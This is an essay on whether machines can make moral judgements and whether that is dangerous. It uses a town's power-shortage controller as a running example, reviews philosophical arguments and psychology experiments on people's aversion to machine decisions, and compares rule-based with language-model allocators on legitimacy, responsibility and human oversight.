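Suppose the controller cuts off Northside and displays the message "Southside's tenants are in greater danger". An operator who said that would be making a moral judgement. The controller may only have compared two numbers and displayed the sentence that a programmer had stored with the larger one. Sison and Redín, among others, think that no machine can do better than this. Philosophers have offered at least four other arguments against machine judgement. Some apply to any controller that ranks people's claims, and others only to a manufacturer who advertises the controller as a moral agent.

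AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes moral judgements to be about what is right or good, in a sense that can't be reduced to anything else. By that standard, a controller that predicts which district the residents would spare is not making a moral judgement, because its output is about the residents' opinions.

### Judgement without rules

Particularists hold that moral judgement does not consist in applying principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Electric heating is normally a reason to keep a home's power on. If floodwater has got into the wiring, the same heating is a reason to cut it off. The argument against machines runs as follows:

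1. A moral judge must respond correctly to new cases, which may differ only slightly from old ones.
2. No set of rules fixes the correct response in every case.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot make moral judgements.

People who are not particularists may also doubt that rules are enough. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) point out that even the utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought every rule of conduct needed exceptions. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a programmer who tells a machine never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not hurting them. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still be pursuing a stand-in and would go wrong in the next case nobody had listed.

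The weak point is the claim that a machine can only follow rules. Dancy, probably the best-known particularist, did not make that claim. In his 2011 exchange with Allen, he cared only that a machine made fitting choices, and he suggested that connectionist machines, the forerunners of today's neural networks, might learn from earlier cases much as children do under guidance. Engineers might even transfer what one machine had learned directly to another, whereas each person has to learn it afresh.

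Allen agreed that no higher principle settles conflicts between rules of thumb, but he thought only experiment could show how well a rule-bound system would perform. He compared the problem to Go, which the best programs then played at an advanced amateur level. He believed methods that would never match the best human judges might still produce something good enough to use.

For the town, particularism is mainly a warning that the council's four written rules will probably give the wrong answer in some shortage. But the rules only have to do better than the alternatives, such as an exhausted operator at midnight. They also cover only a choice between two districts, which leaves less room for surprises than all the situations a full moral agent would have to handle.

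### Sensitivity as a learned skill

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes how a machine might acquire judgement without a list of principles. He thinks that ethical sensitivity has to be robust and reliable, and that children develop it largely by predicting what the people around them will do and correcting their expectations when they are wrong. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour. At three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, although few adults have taught them to.

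Railton thinks machines could learn in a similar way, by observing people and working alongside them, and he doubts they would need human feelings. A program can translate "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" appropriately without feeling nostalgic. It could also model someone's distress and give weight to that person's goals without feeling the distress.

Railton supports his account of human judgement with informal polls of his students. About 80% would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a gut reaction against killing with one's own muscles. Railton therefore asked about beckoning the man onto the track from a distance, and 60% to 70% still said no. But 70% to 90% would wave five workers to safety even if this also drew one bystander onto the track. Most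 students would also trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. Railton concludes that people ask what kind of person would do such a thing, using a model of character built from experience.

Among the students, support for programming a driverless car to save five pedestrians by killing its passenger rose from 35% to 65% over the years. Railton suggests that students had stopped thinking of the car as a character and begun to think about general rules. He notes that the polls were not controlled experiments, but the possibility matters to anyone who surveys the town, because residents might give one answer about what an operator should do and another about what rule a controller should follow.

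Railton also cites the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which holds that an ideally effective and efficient regulator must use a model of the system it regulates. A model of the grid is enough for balancing supply and demand. To limit the harm to residents, the controller would also need a model of the residents, which it would have trouble learning while operating. Unlike a child, who gets years of constant feedback, the controller might encounter three shortages in a winter and receive no report of who suffered.

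### One ranking for everything

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that learning cannot rescue a system whose final product is a single objective function. Such a function ranks every outcome against every other. Population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes and levels of welfare, contains proofs that no complete ranking can satisfy certain conditions that most people find hard to reject. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four:

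- **Quality:** some group of equally and extremely happy people is at least as good as any group, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to share a level between the two, even one just above the bottom.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two groups are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that group is better.
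- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

To see the conflict, suppose that a welfare level of 100 is extremely high, that a life at level 3 is barely worth living, and that a million extra people are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Step | Population | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q: 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 | At least as good as P, 1,000 people at 100 | Dominance addition |
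| 2 | R: 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as Q | Inequality aversion |
| 3 | S: 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than R | Egalitarian dominance |
| 4 | P: 1,000 people at 100 | At least as good as S | Quality |

The first three steps imply that S is better than P, but the last implies that P is at least as good as S. Because these contradict each other, any complete ranking must violate one of the conditions, whether an engineer wrote the ranking or a machine learned it from people.

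Eckersley proposes that high-stakes systems represent uncertainty instead. A system might treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, or assign a 70% probability to one being better. If it leaves outcomes incomparable, at least two of the four comparisons in the circle must be uncertain, because any three definite ones would settle the fourth. If it uses probabilities, every possible ranking violates at least one comparison, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. The system could then act only when one option leads the next by a chosen margin, and otherwise ask a person.

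This theorem has little direct bearing on the town's controller, which divides electricity among people who already exist. Maximising total benefit and proportional fairness can both rank such divisions without cycles. The theorem matters more to another of Eckersley's examples, software that allocates scarce medical resources and must trade length of life against fertility, because those decisions affect who will exist. He thinks similar conflicts are likely between most competing goals, such as freedom and fairness, but the theorem does not prove that.

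His practical advice is still useful. If nobody knows whether 4,000 cold homes are worse than 9,000 dark ones, a controller should not treat the answer as certain. But it must still open a switch when there is no time to consult anyone.

### Acting for the right reasons

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser complained that objections to autonomous weapons tend to be contingent, meaning that they depend on shortcomings that better technology might remove. They wanted an objection that would apply even to a machine whose choices were as good as a person's:

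1. There is a strong moral reason not to leave life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a certain state of mind, such as believing that a consideration counts in favour of the action.
3. Machines have no such states of mind.
4. Therefore, there is a strong moral reason not to leave life-and-death decisions to machines, however well they choose.

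They support this with imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war perfectly but places no value on human life. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a national policy of recruiting thousands like him. Since his conduct is faultless, the unease seems to concern his reasons. But people may just doubt that a sociopath would keep behaving well when nobody was watching, even though the example stipulates that he would.

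*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, disputes the argument. Purves and colleagues do not claim that their argument justifies an absolute ban. They accept that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

The argument could extend beyond war. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) includes the distribution of benefits and burdens among the morally important decisions that people will hand over to robots. But an allocator can pass on somebody else's reasons. If a hospital tosses a coin to choose between two patients with equal claims, the coin has no reason for landing heads, yet few people would object, because the hospital had a good reason to toss it. Likewise, the council's controller spares Southside because the council is concerned about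 cold tenants. If the council had written the rule to punish Northside, residents could complain about the council's motives.

A controller that learns its weights from data is harder to defend in this way, because perhaps nobody had a reason for that particular cut. The company could still have a good reason for using the controller, such as fewer deaths in trials. But a man whose wife died in the cold might reasonably want to know why her street lost power, and he could not find that out from the trial results.

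### Experience and a stake in the outcome

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable or betray people, all without sympathy or guilt, and she thinks that algorithms resemble them in some of the work they do. Her argument is:

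1. A moral agent must be able to value things and to understand what harm means to those who suffer it.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain is able to do this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz sees too little evidence to suppose that algorithms feel anything, though she admits that she cannot prove they don't, just as she cannot prove it of rocks. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. A robot might offer to carry a heavy bag, but on her account the owner's aching arms only trigger an instruction and do not give the robot a reason to help. What engineers call the robot's values are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

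If she is right, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same class. A controller that weighed cold against the number of people affected, without feeling anything, would be only an implicit agent, like a cash machine.

In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That part of her case is weaker now that people change language models' answers by typing arguments, although she could reply that the models still do not care about the reasons.

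Véliz and Railton both cite research on psychopaths. Véliz points out that some have high IQs but no remorse, so intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. Railton notes that psychopaths have poor attention and impulse control and struggle to foresee bad outcomes even for themselves, which he takes as a sign that moral sensitivity and general intelligence develop together. Both could be right about people, but neither finding shows what a machine could learn without emotions, because a psychopath has a human brain in which something has gone wrong.

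Railton also observes that governments and companies have no unified consciousness or emotions, yet they make commitments and hold themselves to norms. Véliz could answer that people with feelings run them. One could give the same answer for a controller whose rules the council wrote.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made the related argument that a judge needs a stake in the outcome. An operator who cuts off the wrong street may face an inquiry, lose her job or lie awake over it, but the controller has nothing to lose. Véliz adds that locking up a robot would be only for show, because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies in effect that blame can still be useful. Robots will sometimes make mistakes, so it argues that a military robot should be able to interpret and respond to people's blame. The robot could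 use the blame as information without minding it. A personal stake can also distort judgement, for instance if an operator who fears an inquiry cuts off whichever district is less likely to complain.

These arguments are about who counts as a moral agent. They give Southside's tenants no reason to prefer a random cut to one that takes account of the cold.

### Outputs that nobody can check

Scott Robbins, van Wynsberghe's co-author, has a different objection, which would apply even to a conscious machine with excellent motives:

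1. People should delegate an output to a machine only if they can check independently whether the machine gets it right.
2. The only way to check an evaluative output, such as "Southside has the stronger claim", is to make another evaluation.
3. Therefore, people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines.

An inspector can check a program's report that a house has electric heating by visiting the house. Since Allen made his comparison with Go, AlphaGo has beaten the best human players. Its engineers could tell whether it was improving because every game of Go has a winner, but there is no agreed way to score a power cut.

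Requiring an independent check on evaluations may be too strict, because judges and nurses don't have one either. People can question them about their reasons, but the answers are further evaluations. Partial checks exist for machines too, such as swapping the districts' labels, but passing them would not show that a controller is right about the cold homes and the dark ones.

This argument applies more directly to a narrow allocator than the others do, because it distinguishes between two designs the town might buy. A controller that applies the council's rules has to establish that the night is freezing and that Southside has more electrically heated homes, and anyone can check both facts. If the controller instead weighs the districts' claims itself, nobody can check its answer in that way. The rule-based controller would be less flexible, however, and might not spare a school full of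 flood victims.

### Acceptable behaviour without an inner life

Wallach and Allen gave the functional reply to all such doubts in a passage that Allen quoted in the 2011 discussion. They wrote that engineers have the same task whether or not machines are genuine moral agents. A tenant who depends on a ventilator needs the power to stay on, even if the controller feels no sympathy.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objected in the same discussion that people might trust a machine that only appeared moral. Véliz worries more that the people behind the machine could escape blame if everyone treated it as the agent. Wallach and Allen had anticipated this point, arguing that calling a machine an agent need not excuse its makers, just as someone who hires a contract killer cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. Both worries are reasons to use the word "moral"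 carefully, but they don't show that a controller should ignore who is cold.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) drop the claim that machines make moral decisions but keep the aim of acceptable behaviour. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and that a value such as dignity cannot be reduced to a computation. In their view, engineers still have to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour still discriminates, so its designers have to restrict what it may do.

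Evans and colleagues distinguish structural ethics, which covers matters like privacy and transparency, from tactical ethics, which deals with conflicts between people's claims. If a coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, and a thirsty customer and someone with dangerously low blood sugar both want it, transparency does not determine who should get it. Human experts therefore identify the morally important facts in advance and write a "profile", a rule for resolving such conflicts.

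For a driverless car, they estimate the expected harm to each person by multiplying the change in that person's speed in a collision by a number for vulnerability and by the probability of the collision. Suppose braking leaves a 50% chance of hitting a cyclist, whose vulnerability is 4 and whose speed would change by 10 metres per second. The expected harm is 0.5 × 4 × 10, or 20. Swerving into a barrier would certainly change the passenger's speed by 15 metres per second, and the passenger's vulnerability is 1, so the expected harm is 15. A profile that minimises the largest expected harm makes the car swerve. If the designers also give the passenger's claim a weight of 1.5, the harm from swerving counts as 22.5, and the car brakes instead.

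With these invented figures, the decision depends on the weight of 1.5. Evans and colleagues want such weights to reflect what the public finds acceptable, and they deny that the weights would merely record how popular each kind of person is. That may be hard to guarantee when the categories can include age and gender. Still, anyone can read and dispute the weight without having to decide whether the car has a mind.

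The council's four rules are already a simple profile. Experts can list most of what matters when a system can only cut a few power lines, but not when it is a general-purpose assistant that may meet almost any situation. AI Impacts holds that machines must make their own moral judgements to be both generally intelligent and good. Even if that is true, a controller does not need general intelligence to open a switch.

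## Is machine judgement itself a threat?

Residents may still object to a machine opening that switch. They could be prejudiced against an unfamiliar technology or responding to real dangers. Psychologists have measured how strongly people feel about machines making such decisions and tried to work out why.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported a series of online experiments with people from the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read a short story in which either a person or a computer made a decision that could ruin or end somebody's life. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide. About 120 people read each version.

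| Decision | Person | Computer | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a car should act when lives are at risk | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

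The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In the driving study, the gap of 1.53 points was 1.6 times the spread. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Participants preferred the human decision-maker even when the child recovered. The two surgery stories aren't perfectly comparable, because only the story in which the child died described the computer as totally lacking in compassion. But in another experiment, the same missile strike ended either well or badly, and participants preferred the officer to the computer by about as much in both cases.

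Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for its ability to think and plan, and the parole committee 3.88. For the ability to feel things like fear and compassion, they rated the computer 1.20 and the committee 3.70. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the gap in acceptability shrank by about 60%. That doesn't prove the ratings caused the aversion, since people who dislike the idea of a computer deciding parole might rate its mind lower because of that dislike.

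More direct tests gave mixed results. Participants thought it more acceptable for a human colonel to order a missile strike if the story described him as able to feel (3.24) than if it didn't (2.76). But a medical computer that spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions scored only 2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat-voiced version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that some people found the emotional computer creepy.

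The aversion fell more when the computer only advised a doctor, or when people could see that it had a higher success rate than the doctor. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 picked a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. In a different experiment, 7% preferred the computer when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% preferred it when its rate was 95%. Participants who read about only the computer did not find it significantly more acceptable at 95% than at 75%.

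An electricity company could therefore publish the controller's record next to its operators' records. The comparison makes most sense for decisions that an operator could have made instead, as in all these stories. Bigman and Gray also tested only decisions with a moral side, so some of what they measured may be a general dislike of leaving important matters to computers.

### Judging what the machine chose

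People also judge a machine's choice separately from whether the machine has the right to choose. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people about four miners on a train without brakes. Either a repairman or a robot could send the train onto a side track, where it would kill another miner but slow down enough to save the four. Thirty-six percent of participants thought it was wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it was wrong not to, and there was no clear difference between their judgements of the repairman and the robot.

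An earlier version of the story had produced a large difference in how people judged the man and the robot. In that version, the lone miner's death was a side effect of saving the others, not the means of stopping the train. When the man diverted the train, 49% of participants thought it was wrong, compared with 13% when the robot did. When the man left the train alone, 15% thought it was wrong, compared with 30% when the robot did.

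A power cut is more like the earlier version, because cold homes are a side effect of reducing demand. Residents might therefore forgive a controller more readily than a human operator for cutting them off, and blame it more for hesitating. But such judgements shift easily. In the newer experiment, 14% of those who judged the man first thought it wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged the robot.

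Some people reject the dilemma. A Canadian survey on robot ethics described a driverless train that could hit either five people or one. Only 37% of participants said it should turn towards the one, compared with about 90% in earlier research with a person at the switch. Many of the rest wrote that a properly designed train could stop, and some complained that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics. The participants were volunteers and students who could read one another's reasons, so the percentages are rough. The objection about design is useful to a town that is deciding whether to buy a spare generator, but it does not settle what a controller should do once the only generator has failed.

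### When people prefer the machine

Recent experiments suggest that the aversion depends on what the machine does. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, report eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about unconscious patients. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when the decision was made by an AI doctor rather than a human one. The difference remained when the AI only gave a recommendation, which suggests that an advisory role does not always reassure people. It disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support or actively ended the life of a patient who had asked to die. Cutting off a tenant's heating is probably more like withdrawing life support from a patient who never had a say.

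People also seem to expect machines to reason in a utilitarian way. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial advisers to favour the greatest total good, and they distrusted advisers that did. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports the researchers' view that trust depends on a system's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. A controller that simply minimised the number of homes without power would use the kind of reasoning these participants expected and distrusted.

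However, people may welcome a machine when it can relieve them of a decision. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) describes two experiments with 5,639 people in all. Participants chose between a $5 donation that would give one child a mosquito net and a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Both protect young children from potentially fatal conditions. Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to an AI, and others could pass it to another participant.

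In the first experiment, mainly with German students, 17% gave the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. These results conflict less with Bigman and Gray's than they appear to, because most participants kept the decision and the human alternative was a stranger rather than a doctor or parole committee. People may also want to avoid a hard choice without thinking a machine should make it.

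Hüholt and Szech think people wanted to avoid responsibility and persuaded themselves that the AI was good at such decisions. In the larger experiment, some choices could lead to a real donation and others were hypothetical. With real donations, 29.7% delegated to the AI, compared with 25.9% with hypothetical ones, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral ability a little higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 out of 5 instead of 2.63.

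The students' explanations only partly fit this account. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Some students may have believed that the AI would choose better, though people who want to avoid responsibility may also be reluctant to say so.

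This matters for allocators because the people who buy them often do not live with the results. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment about imaginary layoffs in which the affected employees preferred a human decision-maker, at least in some conditions. A council that dreads choosing between Northside and Southside might buy a controller that its residents would reject.

The council should take people's discomfort with machine judgement seriously, but that discomfort does not prove that the machine is dangerous. Bigman and Gray point out that aversion to vaccines also affects society, whether or not it is justified.

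### Two controllers

The danger depends on which kind of machine the town buys. Suppose it can choose between two. The rule-based controller applies the council's four published rules. The case-by-case controller uses a language model that reads the meters, the weather forecast and messages from the emergency services, and decides afresh in each shortage who needs power most.

On a freezing night during a power shortage, snow blocks the road to the hospital and a midwife reports that she is delivering a baby by electric light in a house in Northside. The rule-based controller cuts off Northside for the first two hours because Southside has more electrically heated homes. Her message does not affect its decision. The case-by-case controller could use her message to reverse the order, cutting off Southside for the first two hours and Northside for the next two, and most people would probably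 approve.

A week later, a message mentions sixty people in a Northside church hall for choir practice. The case-by-case controller mistakes the hall for an emergency shelter and again cuts off Southside first. A Southside tenant who suspects a mistake has little evidence. To prove it, she would need to see the messages the controller received and show that it misread one. The company could ask the language model for its reasons, but the answer would be newly generated text, which might not describe the computation that led to the cut.

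With the rule-based controller, she could check the facts behind the cut herself and plan ahead. If she uses a breathing machine, she knows from the rules that no cut should last longer than two hours, so she can work out how large a battery to buy. The case-by-case controller might protect her better, but she cannot count on that.

Critics of machine judgement have described several dangers, which do not apply equally to the two controllers. Some would remain if clerks following a rulebook did the same work, so it would be unfair to blame machines for them.

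### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms increasingly make public decisions. He argues that good results alone do not make such decisions legitimate, because the people affected should also be able to understand how the decisions are made and have some part in making them. Complex algorithms make both harder, so a government that relies on them may lose legitimacy even as its decisions improve. The argument resembles an old objection to rule by the wise, that knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule people who cannot follow their reasoning.

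One reply is that results matter greatly when lives are at stake. If the case-by-case controller halved deaths during power cuts, few Southside tenants would want to give that up for a system they could understand. But the company would first have to show that the controller had this advantage. Even then, residents could reasonably ask why they had no say in what it should protect.

People also put up with many rules they do not understand, such as most of the tax code, but they can at least hire an accountant to explain it and vote for politicians who promise to change it. The rule-based controller is better still, because the council can debate its four rules in public and anybody can apply them by hand. It has this advantage because its rules are few and clear. A fixed formula with 200 weights would be just as predictable for an engineer with a copy of it, but most residents could neither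 follow it nor argue about it.

Residents could also help design the case-by-case controller. They could judge past shortages, as participants in the Pittsburgh food project judged imaginary donations, or approve the company's instructions to the language model. But an instruction such as "protect the most vulnerable" leaves the model to decide nearly everything, so residents who approved it would not know which districts the controller would disconnect.

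A hundred clerks working in secret would hardly be more legitimate, but a journalist or a court could question them, and one of them would probably know why Southside had lost power. With a large language model, it's possible that nobody knows, including the people who built it. Residents may have a legal right to challenge a decision, but they can't make much use of it if nobody can tell them what to challenge.

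### The same mistake in every town

Stephen Cave and his colleagues, who have reviewed the risks of machine ethics, worry about many machines sharing one design. A fault in that design could appear in all of them at once, and one set of values could spread among people whose values differ.

Suppose a hundred towns each have one shortage in a winter. If each town has its own operators, who work independently and have a 5% chance of making a serious mistake, about five towns will suffer. The chance that twenty or more will is less than one in a million. If all the towns instead use the same controller, and it has a 5% chance of a fault that shows up in this winter's weather, either no town suffers or all hundred do. The average is still five, but a disaster on that scale is far more likely. Five towns can borrow generators and send people to neighbouring towns for the night, which a hundred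 towns in trouble together cannot do.

When towns share software, engineers can correct a fault in all of them on the same day, but only after someone notices it. The fault may look like normal behaviour if every neighbouring town has it too.

A mistake in a national rulebook would also reach every town. But clerks sometimes notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case and ignore it or telephone head office. This makes them less consistent, but it stops some mistakes from spreading. The rule-based controller will not do this. The case-by-case controller might, since it could recognise that a rule about homes was never meant to leave a maternity ward in the dark. However, if every town uses the same language model, it will probably miss the same problems in all of them.

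Machine judgement could also make different towns follow the same values. With the rule-based controller, each council can write its own rules. A town with many old residents might give priority to heating, while another might want to keep its dairy farms running. If both bought the same case-by-case controller, this difference could disappear without anyone voting to remove it. The kidney experiments showed that language models differ from each other, so the loss of variety would depend partly on how many suppliers the towns used.

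People sometimes want uniform values. A country may decide to allocate donated livers by one national rule so that patients' chances do not depend on where they live. Voters can then hold the government or the health service to account for the rule. They have nobody comparable to blame if a hundred councils happen to buy the same controller because it is the cheapest, and so adopt the priorities built into it.

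### Nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine's decision causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, but neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns can foresee everything it will do. Blaming the machine would be pointless if it cannot understand blame or care about it.

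Many people would reply that taking a risk can be blameworthy even when nobody can predict exactly what will go wrong. A man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though he did not know which child it would bite. Likewise, a company that connects an unpredictable controller to the grid is responsible for connecting it. The law could also make the company pay for any harm, even if the company was not careless.

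Victims can be owed compensation even when nobody is to blame. Suppose the company had tested the case-by-case controller thoroughly and had good reason to expect it to save lives. If the controller then misread a message and someone died, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody may deserve it when a careful surgeon loses a patient. The death could be a tragedy without being an injustice. It would be an injustice if the company had chosen a machine that nobody could explain in order to make itself harder to sue.

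The rule-based controller leaves a much smaller gap. If it wrongly cuts off Southside on a freezing night, investigators can find out whether the council wrote a bad rule, or the company kept poor records or failed to maintain its equipment.

People may feel less responsible for a decision after delegating it, even when they are still responsible. In Hüholt and Szech's larger experiment, participants who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was about a quarter of a point larger when they had delegated to the AI. This does not prove that delegating made them feel less responsible, since people who already felt little responsibility may have been more willing to delegate. Hüholt and Szech also cite research in which observers punished people less for a bad outcome if they had delegated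 the task to a machine rather than a person.

Blame can also fall on the wrong people. Many participants in the Canadian survey blamed the people on the tracks for being there, but nobody did in a similar survey with a person at the switch. The surveys had different participants and surrounding questions, so the comparison is weak. Still, an electricity company could tell a grieving family that their father should have registered his ventilator.

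Large organisations had this problem long before computers. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Machines can help in one way, because a controller can record every meter reading, message and switch operation, while officials forget things and sometimes protect each other. But even a complete record of the case-by-case controller's inputs and outputs may not explain why those inputs led to those outputs.

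### Losing the ability to judge

The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares moral skill with other skills that people lose when machines do the work. People learn to judge well by making real choices, seeing what happens and doing better next time. If machines make the choices, people get less practice. They may eventually be unable to recognise when a machine has chosen badly and somebody needs to intervene.

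How much skill people lose when a machine takes over their decisions depends on how much they learned from making them. An operator who handles three shortages a winter, with seconds to act and no news of who suffered, probably learns little. The Arkansas nurses who used to set people's hours of home care probably learned more, because they met the people and could find out later how they had managed. If a formula set the hours for twenty years and a court then struck it down, the state might have few nurses left who knew how to do it themselves.

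People may delegate their hardest decisions first. In Hüholt and Szech's larger experiment, 16.8% of participants who found the donation choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. People presumably also learn most from difficult choices. But each participant made only one decision, so the experiment could not show whether repeated delegation makes people's judgement worse. Hüholt and Szech describe the loss of moral skill as a theoretical worry.

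Vallor also thinks that technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed it to do so. The rule-based controller might do this, at least for the council. Its members would have to argue about cold homes and dark ones, perhaps more carefully than any operator had time to, and reopen the argument whenever the rules produced a bad result. The case-by-case controller could spare both the operators and the council this effort. The company could still give council members some practice by asking them every autumn to decide ten past shortages before showing them what the controller would have done.

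This danger does not depend on computers. Arkansas's formula would have replaced the nurses' judgement just as thoroughly if clerks had calculated the results by hand.

### Turning the machine against people

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one with a tiny change to its program. They argue that the risk is general, because a machine needs to predict how its actions will affect people in order to protect them, and it can use the same predictions to harm them. They still support research on ethical robots, but they conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that laws have to do so.

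The case-by-case controller would need records of who is ill, who is very old and who lives alone. Anyone who gained control of it could use those records to find the people whom a power cut would hurt most. The rule-based controller needs only the number of electrically heated homes in each district, the temperature and the location of the hospital's line. It would be much less useful to someone who wanted to harm particular people, but it also lacks the information needed to help the midwife.

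Governments used records to persecute people before artificial intelligence existed. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used the country's thorough population registers to find Jews. But a bureaucracy usually needs many people to carry out a cruel policy, and some of them may refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. Changing an automated controller's priorities may take only a few people, which leaves fewer who could resist the policy or expose it.

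That danger applies to both machines. A mayor who wanted to punish the districts that voted against her would once have needed a shift of operators to go along with her, but now she might need only one engineer. If the town had bought the case-by-case controller, she could also tell residents that the machine had judged other people's needs to be greater.

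## Does keeping people in charge solve the problem?

A common answer to the mayor, and to most worries about machine judgement, is to keep people in charge of the machine. They can do this in at least four ways:

- set the rules in advance, as the council did
- approve each decision before the machine carries it out
- let the machine act, and intervene in exceptional cases
- hear appeals afterwards from people who lost out

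The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) uses terms from drone warfare for two intermediate levels of human control. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exemption, it starts to act and the operator can override it. The difference matters most when the operator is busy or unsure. In a power shortage, a system waiting for consent would do nothing, which could mean losing the whole network, while a system managed by exemption would cut power to some customers even if that was the wrong choice.

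The time available limits the choice.

| Decision | Time available | Approve each decision? | Intervene? | Appeal afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Seconds or less | No | Only after the first cut | Only to change future cuts |
| Ambulance dispatch | A minute or so | Yes, if a dispatcher is free | Yes, by redirecting an ambulance | Only to change future practice |
| Organ offer | An hour or less per offer | Yes | Yes, until surgery | Usually too late for that organ |
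| Monthly care assessment | Days or weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can set rules in advance for all four. Organ offers already need human approval in the United States. According to GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, a hospital's transplant programme generally has an hour to answer the first offer of an organ, and each programme after that has 30 minutes. If ten programmes in turn each used their full time, they would take five and a half hours while the organ deteriorated. Care assessments are not under this time pressure, so Arkansas and Australia had time to let somebody correct a result.

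The town can combine these arrangements. The council's rules could determine the first district, an operator could change the choice ten minutes later, and residents could complain the next day. But this only helps if the operator can tell when the controller has made the wrong choice.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that put people in charge of government software. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that an official be free to overrule it, and some require the official to play a meaningful part in the decision. All of them rely on people being able to oversee the software.

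The evidence Green reviews suggests that human reviewers often can't correct software's mistakes. They tend to defer to software even when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often pick the wrong cases. Suppose a formula gets 10 out of every 100 care assessments wrong. A reviewer who corrects four of those, but changes six of the 90 good ones for the worse, leaves 12 people with the wrong hours of care, two more than the formula alone would have.

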